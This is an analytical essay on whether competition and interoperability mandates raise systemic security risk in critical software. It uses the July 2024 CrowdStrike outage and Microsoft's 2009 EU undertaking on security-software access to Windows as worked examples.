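# Competition and interoperability mandates as a source of systemic security risk in critical software and AI

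## Access mandates, privileged software and systemic failure

An access mandate requires a company to let other companies use its system, interface or data, under either a law or a commitment the company has made to a regulator. Competition authorities apply these mandates to companies whose software many other businesses build on, such as operating systems, phone platforms and messaging networks. Hospitals, airlines and banks often run on the same software, so a rule about who may connect to it, and how much access they get, can affect how it fails as well as who profits from it. Can a rule meant to increase competition make critical software easier to break for many users at once?

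Companies that face these mandates usually argue that the mandates create security risks. *SoK* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2025) examined such arguments in American and European competition cases. It found that they are usually logically coherent and based on legitimate security issues, but that companies also use them to fend off competition. Since the same argument can be both legitimate and self-serving, neither a company's warning nor its motive is enough to establish whether a mandate creates a security risk.

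### What regulators ask for, and why

Under a parity rule, rivals get the same access as the platform owner's own products. If the owner's antivirus program can inspect every file as it opens, a rival's program can too. If the owner removes that ability from its own product, parity alone does not require it to let rivals keep it. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law aimed at very large platforms, contains a duty of this kind. Britain's approach has so far been looser. Since 1 April 2026, developers have been able to request access to features of Apple's operating system under a voluntary commitment from Apple, according to *Commitments made in respect of aspects of Apple's mobile platform* (2026), a page from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. In October 2026 the CMA went further and consulted on requiring Apple to open the iPhone's contactless technology on fair and non-discriminatory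 terms.

Other mandates concern data. In 2016, British authorities required nine of the largest banks to let outside companies reach customers' account data through common application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to request data or an action from another (Hamin and Hanson 2024, *User in the middle*, an Atlantic Council guide for policymakers).

Interconnection joins networks that offer the same kind of service, so that a customer of one can reach a customer of another. Telephone companies have long worked this way. Interconnection is harder to impose on a service that developed as a closed system. In 2001 the US communications regulator made AOL open its instant messaging system to competitors as a condition of its merger with Time Warner. AOL scaled back the work a year later, saying it was too difficult, and in 2003 the regulator lifted the requirement.

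A duty to supply requires a dominant company to deal with a business it would rather refuse, and sometimes to build what is needed to do so. Enel, an Italian energy group, wanted its app for finding and reserving car-charging stations to work on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later citing security and resources. Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that such a refusal can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform, provided that the owner developed the platform for outsiders to use and it makes the app more attractive. If no suitable template exists, the owner may refuse when building one would compromise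 the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must build one within a reasonable time, and may charge for it where appropriate. The duty can therefore require a company to write code for new interfaces, which may introduce new errors.

The economic case for these mandates rests largely on network effects. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, so a newcomer with a better product but no users struggles to grow. The OECD's *Data portability, interoperability and competition* explains that interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together, lowers this barrier to entry while keeping the benefit of a large network. The concern with operating systems is slightly different. The owner profits from having many outside programs, but if it sells a program that competes with them, it has a reason to reserve the best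 functions for its own.

Whether the mandates work is disputed. The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) reported new opportunities for developers and more control for users, though the Commission enforces the law it was reviewing. Gatekeepers, the large platforms the law covers, told the Commission during the review that interoperability is costly and raises security concerns. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, supporters of open standards replied that public standards are safer because outside experts can audit them.

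### One computer and its antivirus program

An office computer runs Windows, with a browser, a word processor and an antivirus program from a company other than Microsoft. The browser and the word processor run in user mode. Windows gives each of them a private region of memory, so neither can alter the other's data or the operating system's. If the word processor crashes, the user can reopen it.

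All code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, shares one region of memory, according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*. This includes drivers, which are components that extend the kernel. A driver can therefore corrupt the operating system's own data by writing to the wrong address, and a driver failure crashes the whole computer.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* gives several reasons why antivirus programs use kernel drivers. These drivers have privileged access, which means they can do things that ordinary programs cannot. A kernel driver can monitor the entire machine. Windows notifies it when a program starts or a file changes, and the driver can block the action. It can load early during start-up, before malicious code that hides there, and is hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights.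 It may also be faster for some work, such as inspecting heavy network traffic.

Running security software in the kernel makes a system less resilient because kernel code, in Microsoft's words, "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". A vendor can reduce this risk by keeping only a small sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and moving the rest, such as handling updates and interpreting files, into user mode, where a crash is recoverable. Microsoft sells a rival security product and might benefit if competitors left the kernel, but it also uses kernel drivers for its own security software, and the engineering argument does not depend on its commercial interests.

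The antivirus program also changes the computer's attack surface, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. The program closes some routes by catching malicious files, but opens others because it must read suspicious files to judge them and accepts updates from its maker over the internet.

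On this machine, the driver is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. An IT department can cope with one failed computer. But when ten thousand organisations run the same driver and receive the same update on the same morning, they form a monoculture, a population of users who share one product's faults. A single mistake can then cause a systemic failure, disabling many of them at once. Kernel access determines how badly each machine fails, while the number that fail at once depends on how many customers the vendor has and how quickly it distributes updates.

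### Fault, attack and leak

The term "security risk" covers at least three different harms that call for different precautions, but debate about mandates tends to treat them as one.

Privileged software can cause widespread failures without an attack. In July 2024, CrowdStrike shipped a defective update that its driver mishandled, and customers' computers crashed. The obvious defences are testing and gradual release. If a vendor first updates one machine in a hundred and waits for problems to appear, a defective update will break far fewer machines.

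In an attack through a privileged party, an intruder compromises a company that users already trust. On 20 January 2026, attackers broke into a regional update server for eScan, an Indian antivirus product, and sent customers malware disguised as an update. The company said the malware was distributed for about two hours and the affected servers then stayed offline for more than eight (The Hacker News, 2026). The malware blocked further eScan updates, so the company could not repair machines automatically. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) reports that it also falsified the last update date shown in the program to keep users from noticing.

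Data collected by Kaspersky, a competing antivirus maker, showed infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia. The company called attacks through security updates rare. It also noted that these attackers could have used the trust operating systems place in security products to plant code in the kernel, but stayed in user mode, where they were easier to catch. Moving antivirus software out of the kernel would not have closed this route, because any program that updates itself offers a similar way in, though it would limit what a more ambitious intruder could do next. The pattern extends well beyond antivirus. Microsoft's annual report on digital threats (2026) describes attacks as moving increasingly through the trusted relationships that connect software, suppliers and partners.

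Privileged access can also lead to leaks, without a malfunction or a break-in. Microsoft gives many security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare protection for their customers. In March 2012, Microsoft said that published attack code appeared to match the details it had given these partners (Microsoft, 2012). Two months later, Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that one partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its confidentiality agreement and was no longer in the programme.

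In 2025, Microsoft suspected another leak after hackers breached more than 400 agencies and companies through flaws in its SharePoint software. It did not publicly establish how the hackers had learned of the flaws, but it reduced what it shares with partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), those partners no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw, and they now get a general written description when the fix comes out. Chinese members had previously received information at least 24 hours earlier.

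Microsoft could narrow the terms of this programme so quickly partly because no regulator had ordered it to run the programme. A company under a mandate might first have to justify the same step to an authority. Revoking access also works less well here than against the other harms, because it can stop a careless or compromised vendor from doing more damage but cannot make leaked information secret again.

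### How a mandate can raise or lower the risk

A mandate can give more companies privileged access to a system. Each has its own programmers, employees and servers, and an attacker can target the weakest company. Hamin and Hanson accept that interoperability increases the number of parties users must trust, but argue that the task is to manage that trust, as security engineers do all the time. A bad antivirus update reaches only the vendor's own customers, which limits the damage. This limit is imperfect because an intruder who already controls a machine can install another vendor's legitimate but flawed driver on it. Windows has a blocklist of vulnerable drivers for that reason.

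A mandate can also make many companies depend on one shared interface. A mistake in that interface affects all of them, and it may be slow to fix because they have to change together. Hamin and Hanson describe such a delay with MIFARE Classic, a widely used contactless card. Researchers exposed serious weaknesses in its encryption in 2008, yet many card readers still accept it alongside its safer successor, so an attacker can force a reader back to the weak version. No competition authority caused this delay, but a mandated interface with thousands of users would face the same inertia.

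Landis and colleagues distinguish vetting concerns from engineering concerns, a distinction that fits these two routes fairly well. Companies raise a vetting concern when they object to outsiders whose standards they cannot guarantee, and the answer is to check who gets in. An engineering concern arises when the two systems have no safe way to connect, so someone has to build one. Opening a phone's payment chip involves both. Vetting can also harm competition, because a platform owner that decides who is safe enough to connect can use that power to keep competitors out or charge them for entry.

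Mandates can also reduce risk. If rival products cannot work properly on a dominant platform, its customers end up with the owner's product and are exposed to the same faults, which is why Hamin and Hanson connect deliberate incompatibility with monocultures. Giving several antivirus makers access can spread customers across products, so that one bad update disrupts fewer of them, although more makers also means more chances of a bad update. The benefit is lost if most customers leave the owner's product for the same rival, because that creates another monoculture.

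The remaining benefit comes from replacing improvised access with a controlled interface. Outsiders who want access badly enough often get it without the platform's permission. Financial apps, for example, used to ask customers for their bank passwords and then log in as the customer to copy the data, a practice known as screen scraping. An API can share the account balance and nothing else. In this arrangement, called mediated access, the platform checks and limits each request. A mandate that requires mediated access may leave users safer than no mandate, provided that the improvised route was actually being used and closes afterwards.

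### What would have happened without the mandate?

Because a mandate can either weaken or improve security, an incident on a platform subject to one proves little by itself. A more useful test is to ask what would have happened without the mandate. Landis and colleagues take a similar approach when they compare a proposed connection with the security the system already provides and the compromises its owner already accepts. They note that personal computers run almost any software while games consoles allow very little, and they attribute this more to the makers' choices about security and business than to any basic technical difference. Without a mandate, an owner chooses the design that suits it, which is not necessarily the safest.

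Suppose an antivirus driver crashes on a million Windows computers while a parity rule is in force. Whether the mandate contributed depends on what the platform owner would have done without it. The owner might have let the vendor into the kernel anyway, because a wide choice of security products helps to sell an operating system. In that case the mandate added nothing to the risk. Or the owner might have reserved the kernel for its own antivirus program. This crash would then not have occurred, but many of those computers would have depended on the owner's driver, so the fair comparison is with the faults that driver would have had. The owner might instead have moved every antivirus program, including its own, into user mode. The crash would then have been avoidable, but parity itself permits that move, so the mandate is to blame only if its terms, or the regulator's reading of them, obstructed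 it. Because the owner might have made that move years after first granting access, a mandate can also cause harm later, by preserving access that the owner would by then have withdrawn.

After the CrowdStrike outage, the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, argued that public policy had contributed to it, because Microsoft had opened its kernel to outside vendors under pressure from European regulators. This argument describes the order of events, but to show that the policy caused the outage, one would also need to know what Microsoft would have done without that pressure.

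Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a mandate, so the evidence has to come from what the owner did before it, what the owner did with products or in countries it did not cover, and what comparable companies chose when no regulator was pressing them. Claims about a mandate's benefits need the same evidence. Plaid, an American company that links apps to bank accounts, announced in May 2023 that it had moved all its traffic with major banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, from screen scraping to APIs. The US consumer finance regulator did not propose its rule on access to such data until that October. The prospect of a rule may have hurried the banks, but they adopted the safer interface before any American mandate required it.

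## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Falcon, a product of the American security company CrowdStrike, monitors business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed millions of Windows machines, causing what many regard as the largest IT outage in history. Whether an access mandate contributed depends on how the failure happened and which of its causes CrowdStrike could have removed on its own.

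### How one file crashed Windows

Falcon runs a program called the sensor on each customer's computer to monitor activity and block what looks malicious. Part of the sensor is a kernel driver. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code in occasional releases. Between releases, it sends out small files, called channel files, that change what the sensor looks for, so the sensor can respond to a new attack technique without new code. A component of the sensor called the content interpreter compares the patterns in these files with activity on the computer. Although the files contain data rather than code, the driver reads them inside the kernel.

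Every pattern follows a template in the sensor's code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor release in February 2024 added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to each other. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that gathered the inputs supplied only 20.

This mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months because no pattern used the 21st field. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in that field, so the interpreter never looked up the missing value. The template passed a stress test on 5 March. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the first pattern based on the template the same day and three more in April, and all four worked.

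On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which gave a specific value to match in the 21st field. Its checking tool, the content validator, checked both against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' computers, the interpreter had only 20 inputs, but the new pattern required it to read a 21st.

The inputs were stored as a list of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. The interpreter had no bounds check to confirm that a requested item was in the list, so it read whatever came next in memory and used it as a 21st address. This is called an out-of-bounds read. The code did check for an empty address, but this one contained a leftover value that pointed to no valid memory. Because the error happened in the kernel, Windows stopped the whole computer.

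Microsoft examined customers' crash reports and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had made an out-of-bounds read. It did not trace how the channel file led to the error, so the detailed explanation comes from CrowdStrike. Microsoft's crash data is consistent with that explanation, because the recorded position in the list is that of a 21st item.

Attackers can sometimes use memory errors to take over a computer, but CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) concluded that they could not have used this one to run their own code or gain extra permissions. The faulty code could read memory but not change it, and used what it read only as text to compare with a pattern. An outside review reached the same conclusion, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). The outage was therefore an accident, not a breach, though CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later saw criminals exploit it in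 phishing messages.

### Why the computers could not repair themselves

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Some American accounts date the release to 18 July because it was still evening on the west coast. The file reached only Windows computers that were online during that period and had the February version of the sensor or a later one. Mac and Linux computers did not crash because the update was for the Windows sensor, so the outage is not evidence that their design was safer.

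Withdrawing the file did not help computers that already had it on disk. Each time one restarted, the driver loaded early in start-up, read the file and crashed again. A corrected file was available online, but the computer had to keep running long enough to download it. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* mentions customers who recovered by restarting several times, presumably because the download sometimes finished before the next crash.

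Otherwise, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows for repairs, delete the faulty file and restart. Many companies encrypt their disks to protect the data on stolen laptops, and repairing those machines might also require a recovery key, a separate code for each computer. Microsoft's instructions suggested looking up the key on a phone.

Microsoft soon released a tool that ran from a USB stick and deleted the file automatically. Someone still had to insert the stick, select it during start-up and, on an encrypted machine, often type in the recovery key, according to Microsoft's *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices* (2024). Another version worked over an office network, but the IT department had to set up a server for it first.

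Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days after the crash (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). By the end of 29 July (UTC), the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete. This took ten days, although CrowdStrike had corrected the mistake on its own servers in little more than an hour.

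### Why so many failed together

CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code in stages. Its own staff received a new version first, then customers who had volunteered to try it early, and then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent channel files to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay behind on the code.

CrowdStrike wanted to release updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. It also trusted the content validator, the stress test in March and the four earlier patterns that had worked. Microsoft had certified the sensor's code, but the certification tests used the channel files that existed at the time. Months later, the certified driver could therefore read a new file that Microsoft had never tested. A platform owner that vets outside code before allowing it into the kernel may not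 have vetted the data that later changes how the code behaves.

Staged release would very probably have caught this fault. A computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified the driver about a named pipe, which did not require a rare combination of hardware and settings. If the first stage had covered one computer in a hundred, roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release does make customers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack. In this case the wait would probably have done little harm, since CrowdStrike had designed the update to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

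A lawsuit by Delta Air Lines concerns an even simpler precaution, testing the update on a single computer. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, citing its allegation that such a test would have revealed the error. The ruling decided only that this part of the case could continue, but CrowdStrike's own analysis supports the allegation. The company had run its original test pattern through the interpreter but did not do the same with each new pattern before release.

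Staged release was already known in the industry. In 2007 a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, also crashed Windows computers. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages, built a way to return a computer automatically to a working state, and removed code from the kernel, according to a statement by Representative Eric Swalwell in the congressional hearing record *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

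### Scale and cost

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft had to estimate the number because it collects only a sample of crash reports, and only from customers who agree to send them.

The outage had large effects because many of the computers belonged to large companies and state governments. CrowdStrike had 17.7% of the market for this kind of security software, according to Swalwell, but Meyers said its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states. The outage grounded flights, closed shops, interrupted bank transactions and disrupted emergency call systems.

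Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and that the cancellations delayed some 1.3 million customers, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer asked why other airlines had recovered much faster, and blamed Delta's decisions about its IT systems. The companies are arguing about who should pay, so neither is impartial. But if other airlines did recover sooner from the same fault, the faulty file alone cannot explain why Delta took so long.

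The best evidence on hospitals comes from a project that was already monitoring them for ransomware attacks. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues repeatedly checked whether American hospitals' internet-facing systems responded. Immediately after the update, they found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, or 34%. Of the 1,098 affected services they identified, they judged 239 directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services returned within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

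These checks could show that a system had stopped responding but not why, so some failures may have had other causes. Given the timing, CrowdStrike probably caused most of them. Connections for sharing patient records failed 128 times on 19 July, compared with an average of six times a day over the previous two weeks. The study covered hospitals that use one company's records software, and it did not measure harm to patients.

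The most widely quoted cost estimate, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. It puts losses at $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in banking and about $860 million at six airlines, but only $36 million in manufacturing, the largest group by revenue. Parametrix produced these figures with its own financial model, using its data on past outages and its monitoring of some 6,000 technology businesses, rather than by adding up losses that companies had reported.

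The estimate appeared five days after the crash, while repairs were still under way. It counts direct losses, which the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes as lost revenue and increased expenses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) acknowledges that the true impact is probably higher because the model leaves out knock-on losses at other businesses. The estimate also excludes smaller companies, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States. It is therefore more useful as a rough guide to which industries suffered most than as a total for the outage.

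Other estimates cover insured losses, the loss to a single company, or legal liability. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Parametrix put insured losses for the Fortune 500 alone at $540 million to $1.08 billion, which is only part of their total loss because large companies bear much of such a loss themselves. Delta put its own loss at about $500 million, after subtracting $50 million saved on fuel from $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs (Gizmodo). CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability to Delta at under $10 million (Fortune, 2024), but liability can be much less than the customer's loss.

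### Which causes CrowdStrike controlled

Four conditions were necessary for a failure of this size. The interpreter ran with kernel privilege, so its error stopped the whole computer. It had no bounds check, so a mistake in a data file caused a crash. CrowdStrike released the file to everyone at once, so nobody could stop the rollout after the first failures. Many large organisations used the same product, so the crashes interrupted essential services in many places on the same day.

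CrowdStrike could have added a bounds check and released its updates in stages without help from Microsoft, its customers or a regulator. The bounds check would have prevented this crash, and staged releases would have limited the damage from this mistake and from others that nobody had foreseen.

Microsoft partly decided whether security software ran in the kernel, because it allowed outside drivers in Windows and determined what security software could do without them. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that much work remained before Windows could support a strong security product with no kernel driver. Microsoft's advice on small kernel sensors implies that it thought vendors could already interpret their files in user mode. Both can be right, because CrowdStrike may have needed a driver to see and block activity without needing to interpret channel files inside it. If the interpreter had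 run in user mode, the same error would probably have stopped part of Falcon but left Windows running, with weaker protection until Falcon restarted.

CrowdStrike had the least control over concentration, since its customers chose the product separately and had no reason to consider how many others used it. The company also presents its size as a benefit. Meyers told Congress that each new customer improves security for the rest, because an attack on one provides information that helps protect the others. This is a real advantage of a large shared network, but that network also delivered the faulty file.

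An access mandate could have influenced kernel privilege by discouraging Microsoft from closing the kernel to outsiders, and concentration by helping a competitor to Microsoft's own security software grow. It did not require CrowdStrike to omit a bounds check or to update every customer at once.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published on 6 August 2024, identified six weaknesses and a fix for each. Some fixes were already in use by then, and the company gave dates for the others.

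| Weakness | Fix | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The tools that build the sensor did not compare the number of fields with the number of inputs | The tools now make this comparison. CrowdStrike found no other template with the same mismatch | In use from 27 July |
| The interpreter had no bounds check, and the sensor supplied only 20 inputs | CrowdStrike added the check and supplied the 21st input | Check added 25 July; both fixes due for existing sensors by 9 August |
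| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests now try specific values in every field | Complete for existing templates by 6 August |
| The validator relied on the template's count of 21 inputs | The validator checks patterns against the inputs that the sensor actually supplies | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new pattern in the interpreter | Every new pattern goes through this test before release | In use by 6 August |
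| Channel files went to all customers at once | Files go to successively larger groups, and CrowdStrike can withdraw them if problems appear | In use by 6 August |

The first five fixes make a similar mistake less likely, while the sixth limits the harm if a different mistake gets through. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they receive channel files, so a hospital can now update its test computers first and its most important systems last. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can keep a computer on a particular version, although a computer kept there for long misses newer protection.

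CrowdStrike has also tried to remove the need for someone to visit each machine. The sensor can now detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it to safe mode. This matters because testing and staged release will not catch every fault, and in 2024 much of the damage came from how long repairs took. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review its code and release process, but the evidence that these changes work comes mainly from CrowdStrike itself.

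Falcon still uses a kernel driver. In July 2025 CrowdStrike argued that kernel access remained critical because attackers also operate in the kernel by exploiting flaws in legitimate drivers. It said it would adopt alternatives outside the kernel once they offered equal protection and speed. Microsoft has to build those alternatives into Windows and has begun redesigning it to provide them.

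## Microsoft's 2009 undertaking and whether it caused the outage

Within days of the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally wall off Windows as Apple does its own system, because in 2009 it had promised European regulators to give outside security companies the same depth of access to Windows as Microsoft's own products. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* says the remark came at the very end of the Journal's report, and Neowin's *Microsoft points finger at the EU for not being able to lock down Windows* notes that the Journal paraphrased it. If the claim is right, an access mandate kept CrowdStrike's driver in the kernel. Microsoft published the 2009 promise in full, so anyone can check the claim against the text.

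### How the duty arose

In November 2002 a US court approved a settlement of the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The case concerned middleware, meaning programs such as browsers and media players on which other software can build. The settlement, later amended as the US Department of Justice's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009), required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces that its own middleware used to obtain services from Windows. A rival browser could then use the same interfaces as Microsoft's browser.

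The judgment made an exception for security. Microsoft could withhold parts of an interface if disclosing them would compromise particular installations of antivirus, encryption or similar systems, for instance by revealing keys. Before licensing any interface related to antivirus technology, it could also require the applicant to have no history of software piracy, show a business need for the interface, and meet objective standards for being a genuine and viable company. Microsoft could also make the applicant pay for outside testing of its program. The judgment expired in 2011.

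The European Commission, pursuing a different problem, found in March 2004 that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. Part of the abuse was withholding information that rival makers of work group servers, which handle an office's shared files and printing, needed to connect their products properly with Windows PCs. The Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose enough for competitors to make their software work better with Windows, according to *Microsoft's European Union Court Battle* (2012), a university case study. Microsoft appealed and lost on the main points in September 2007. Neither the American judgment nor the European decision was about antivirus makers' access to the kernel.

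That fight began in 2006, over Windows Vista. Some antivirus products patched the kernel, altering its code or internal tables while it ran, so that they could check files before Windows opened them and processes before Windows started them. Malware used the same method to hide. In 2005 Microsoft had begun to block patching in the 64-bit editions of Windows with PatchGuard, a feature that periodically checks the kernel and stops the computer if it finds an alteration. Few people used those editions then, but many more would move to them with Vista.

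Symantec and McAfee, two of the largest antivirus companies, objected that PatchGuard disabled some of their defences along with the malware. They were also suspicious of the timing, because Microsoft had just started selling its own security product. McAfee published its complaint in a full-page newspaper advertisement in October 2006. The Commission was already questioning Microsoft about Vista's security features, and later that month Microsoft agreed to build new interfaces through which security products could do some of what they had done by patching. It kept PatchGuard and delivered the interfaces in 2008 with Vista's first service pack.

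PatchGuard let third-party drivers run in the kernel but stopped them from modifying it. The new interfaces gave those drivers a more orderly way to work with Windows, which notified a vendor's driver of an event and received a reply. The drivers still ran in the kernel with the same privileges, so a fault in one could crash the machine.

The Internet Governance Project argues that public policy contributed to the outage, but it describes Vista as about to launch in 2009, which conflates this dispute with the later undertaking. Vista had been on sale to consumers since January 2007. By the time Microsoft gave the undertaking, third-party security drivers had been running in the Windows kernel for years, and Microsoft had already built interfaces for them.

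The promise came out of two Commission investigations, one into the bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows and the other into interoperability. Microsoft offered to settle both in the summer of 2009, according to Directions on Microsoft (2009), a firm that analyses the company. Rivals and trade associations commented on the drafts, and Microsoft made about 20 changes. In a statement that October, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, said that one change responded to feedback from security vendors by ensuring that Microsoft would disclose certain interfaces its own security products used (Smith, 2009). Microsoft had released a free antivirus program, Security Essentials, the week before the statement.

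The two halves of the settlement had different legal force. The Commission made the browser commitments binding, so it could fine Microsoft up to 10% of its turnover for breaking them without proving that Microsoft had broken competition law. Agence Europe's *Commission and Microsoft put end to Internet Explorer saga* reported that the interoperability undertaking was voluntary. According to SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* (2009), it remained informal for the Commission, although it gave other companies assurances that they could enforce privately. The Commission said it would watch the undertaking's effects and take them into account in its interoperability investigation, which was still open. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to comply, but the Commission would have had to bring a new case or finish the old one to punish a breach.

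### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft published *Public Undertaking by Microsoft* on 16 December 2009. Most of it concerns office documents, servers and web standards. Only paragraph 42 covers security software. It requires Microsoft to document the Windows interfaces "called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" and make them available to outside security products.

How much access rivals get therefore depends on what Microsoft's own products use. The undertaking defines those products as Security Essentials, Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010 (a program for businesses), and their successors. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that now comes with Windows, is an obvious successor to Security Essentials. It is less clear whether the definition covers the separate Defender service that large organisations buy to detect and investigate attacks, the Microsoft product that competes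 most directly with Falcon.

Paragraph 42 does not mention the kernel, but it can cover kernel interfaces because the undertaking defines APIs to include callback interfaces, through which Windows notifies a program that something has happened. Antivirus drivers depend on these callbacks, and rivals were entitled to them as long as Microsoft's own product used them inside the kernel. A platform owner can satisfy this kind of parity requirement by reducing its own product's access. If Microsoft's product stopped using the callbacks, paragraph 42 would no longer require Microsoft to offer them to anyone.

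The undertaking also allows Microsoft to change its interfaces, but it must document new ones by the time it gives outsiders the first reasonably stable test version of the Windows release that contains them. Microsoft would therefore have had to show competitors a redesign early, roughly as it has since done by choice.

The undertaking treats security risks differently from the American judgment. If publishing an interface would create such risks, Microsoft may leave it out of its public documentation, but must then license it to security vendors royalty-free, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The undertaking also lists no vetting conditions, though fair terms could presumably include safety tests that every vendor must pass, provided that Microsoft's own product passes them too.

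The undertaking also forbade Microsoft to circumvent its commitments, but paragraph 47 let the company end the undertaking after ten years if it gave a year's notice. Microsoft could therefore have been free of it from 16 December 2019, more than four and a half years before the outage.

Microsoft could have given notice to end the undertaking it blamed, but it appears never to have done so. No such notice is publicly known, and the spokesman's remark in July 2024 makes sense only if Microsoft thought the undertaking still applied. Without it, Microsoft would still have been bound by the EU's general ban on abuse of dominance. Since March 2024, Windows has also been subject to the Digital Markets Act, under which Microsoft files a separate compliance report.

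### The Commission's reply

The Commission denied responsibility. A spokesperson told Euronews that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security "in line with EU competition law", and that it had raised no security concerns with the Commission before or after the incident (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). The spokesperson added that the outage was not limited to the European Union. The Commission also argued that competition makes IT systems more resilient, because a breakdown at one supplier then cannot reach every customer (Stieffatre, *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*). It still held this position in September (Crofts and Hirst, 2024, *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*).

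The point about geography is weak because Microsoft sells much the same Windows everywhere and paragraph 42 has no territorial limit, so a promise made in Brussels could affect computers in Atlanta. The argument about resilience is better, since most Windows computers, including those protected by Defender or by CrowdStrike's competitors, kept running. But that argument does not explain why Falcon's driver had to run where its failure could crash Windows.

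Microsoft's silence about security is the most telling part of the reply. If Microsoft had believed the undertaking was endangering its customers, it would have had strong reason to tell the regulator, or to end the undertaking once it could. When the undertaking took effect, Smith called it the most comprehensive commitment to interoperability in the history of the software industry and gave no warning about security. Microsoft may still have seen a problem, since companies avoid reopening old cases for many reasons. The Commission's phrase "in line with EU competition law" also leaves open whether it would have accepted any particular redesign.

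### What else Microsoft could have done

Kernel drivers from outside security companies were common before the undertaking. The faulty Symantec update that crashed Windows computers was in 2007, two years earlier. So the undertaking did not bring these drivers into the kernel, but it may have kept them there by stopping Microsoft from doing something safer. Microsoft had at least four options.

| Microsoft's choice | Does paragraph 42 allow it? | Likely result on 19 July 2024 |
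|---|---|---|
| Leave the kernel open to outside security drivers | Yes | The outage as it happened |
| Leave the kernel open, but require vendors to release updates in stages | Yes, if the rule applies equally to Microsoft | Far fewer computers crash |
| Reserve the kernel for Microsoft's own security product | No | Falcon cannot stop Windows, but more customers probably depend on Microsoft's driver |
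| Move all security products, including Microsoft's, into user mode | Yes, if Microsoft documents the interface | Part of Falcon fails and Windows probably keeps running |

Paragraph 42 barred Microsoft only from reserving the kernel for its own product. Requiring staged updates would have been much less work than redesigning Windows, and Microsoft later did require them, with no loosening of European competition law. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, Microsoft's programme for security vendors, must now release updates gradually and monitor them for problems.

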